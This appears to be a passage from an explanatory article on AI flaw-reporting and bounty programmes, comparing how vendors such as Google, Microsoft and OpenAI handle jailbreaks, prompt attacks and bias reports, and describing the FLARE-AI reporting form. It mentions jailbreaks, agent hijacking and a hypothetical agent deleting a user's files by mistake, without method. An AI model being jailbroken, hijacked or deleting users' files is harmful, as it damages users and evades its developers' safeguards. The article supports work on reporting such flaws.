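Eight vendors said they excluded problems because there was too little demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the problem could not be reproduced. Only two said they could not patch the problem, which is the reason OpenAI has emphasised since 2023.

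Companies that accept reports of AI flaws usually pay the same for them as for other vulnerabilities. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for such flaws, 20 used the same scale for both, four paid less and nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious security flaw.

Google explains its exclusions more fully than most companies. Piao and colleagues report that it told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google sends abuse problems, which it describes as often inherent to a product's features, to a separate reward programme and rates them by impact and probability. When Longpre and colleagues looked at the rules of Google's AI bounty in January 2026, it accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and directed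 reports of prohibited content elsewhere.

By August 2025, Microsoft had made more changes to its AI rules than any other vendor, mostly to how it sets rewards. It publishes a separate table of severity ratings for AI flaws, which covers inputs that reliably make a model produce a highly unexpected output. These are close to what attackers would have looked for in the Google Brain contest.

Bias did worse, as Piao and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of discrimination, toxicity or misinformation, although these accounted for 41 per cent of the publicly reported incidents in their study. The incident figures come largely from press coverage, which probably over-represents harms that make good stories. A few companies accept bias reports within their ordinary bounties. The travel site Skyscanner, for example, gives researchers a sample query for "AI Bias Testing".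 Kucenko and colleagues searched for programmes that called themselves bias bounties, so they would probably have missed Skyscanner's.

Longpre and colleagues likewise write that many AI bounties concentrate on security and exclude bias, fairness and misinformation, citing a 2024 paper on safe harbours rather than a new count. Their survey of 12 reporting systems found other obstacles. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Someone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each, because developers rarely share reports with competitors.

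Longpre's team built FLARE-AI, a free reporting form, to deal with this. It accepts any kind of flaw, has six required fields and can send one report to several developers and incident databases. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. FLARE-AI makes reporting easier for people who find bias, but it doesn't pay them.

### Why safety reports were easier to sell

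Companies have not explained why they opened safety bounties and not bias bounties, but their rules suggest one possible reason. The safety problems they pay for involve an attacker, while a problem like biased software at a bank does not. The attacker may want to hijack an agent, copy a model or learn how to make a weapon, and the company can foresee the bad press and lawsuits if that person succeeds.

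Safety reports are also easier to judge than bias reports. A triager can check whether a model answered all five questions, or whether a hijack worked in half of the attempts, without deciding what counts as fair. One person with an account can usually produce the evidence for a safety problem, but often can't for bias. The companies also already had suitable staff and platforms. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort reports for the new programme together and can pass them between the two bounties.

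External pressure may also matter. Three of the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues considered most supportive of AI reports said they followed safety frameworks, such as AI companies' voluntary commitments or the Hiroshima Process international code of conduct. A company that has promised governments it will manage dangerous capabilities has a reason to pay for reports of jailbreaks, but might not have the same reason to pay for reports of bias. The two explanations are hard to separate, because governments also tend to worry most about harms caused by an attacker.

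The 2020 report's examples of safety problems show how much payment can depend on whether there is an attacker. According to ITPro, a problem qualifies for OpenAI's programme only if an attacker can abuse it to cause material harm. An agent that deleted a user's files by mistake would seem to fit the programme's category of other harmful actions, but might fail that general condition. One of the opening questions on the FLARE-AI form is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The driver who filmed the detector missing pedestrians in snow would answer no. If nobody had been hurt, her report would count as a hazard, and she could send it to an incident database, which would not pay her.
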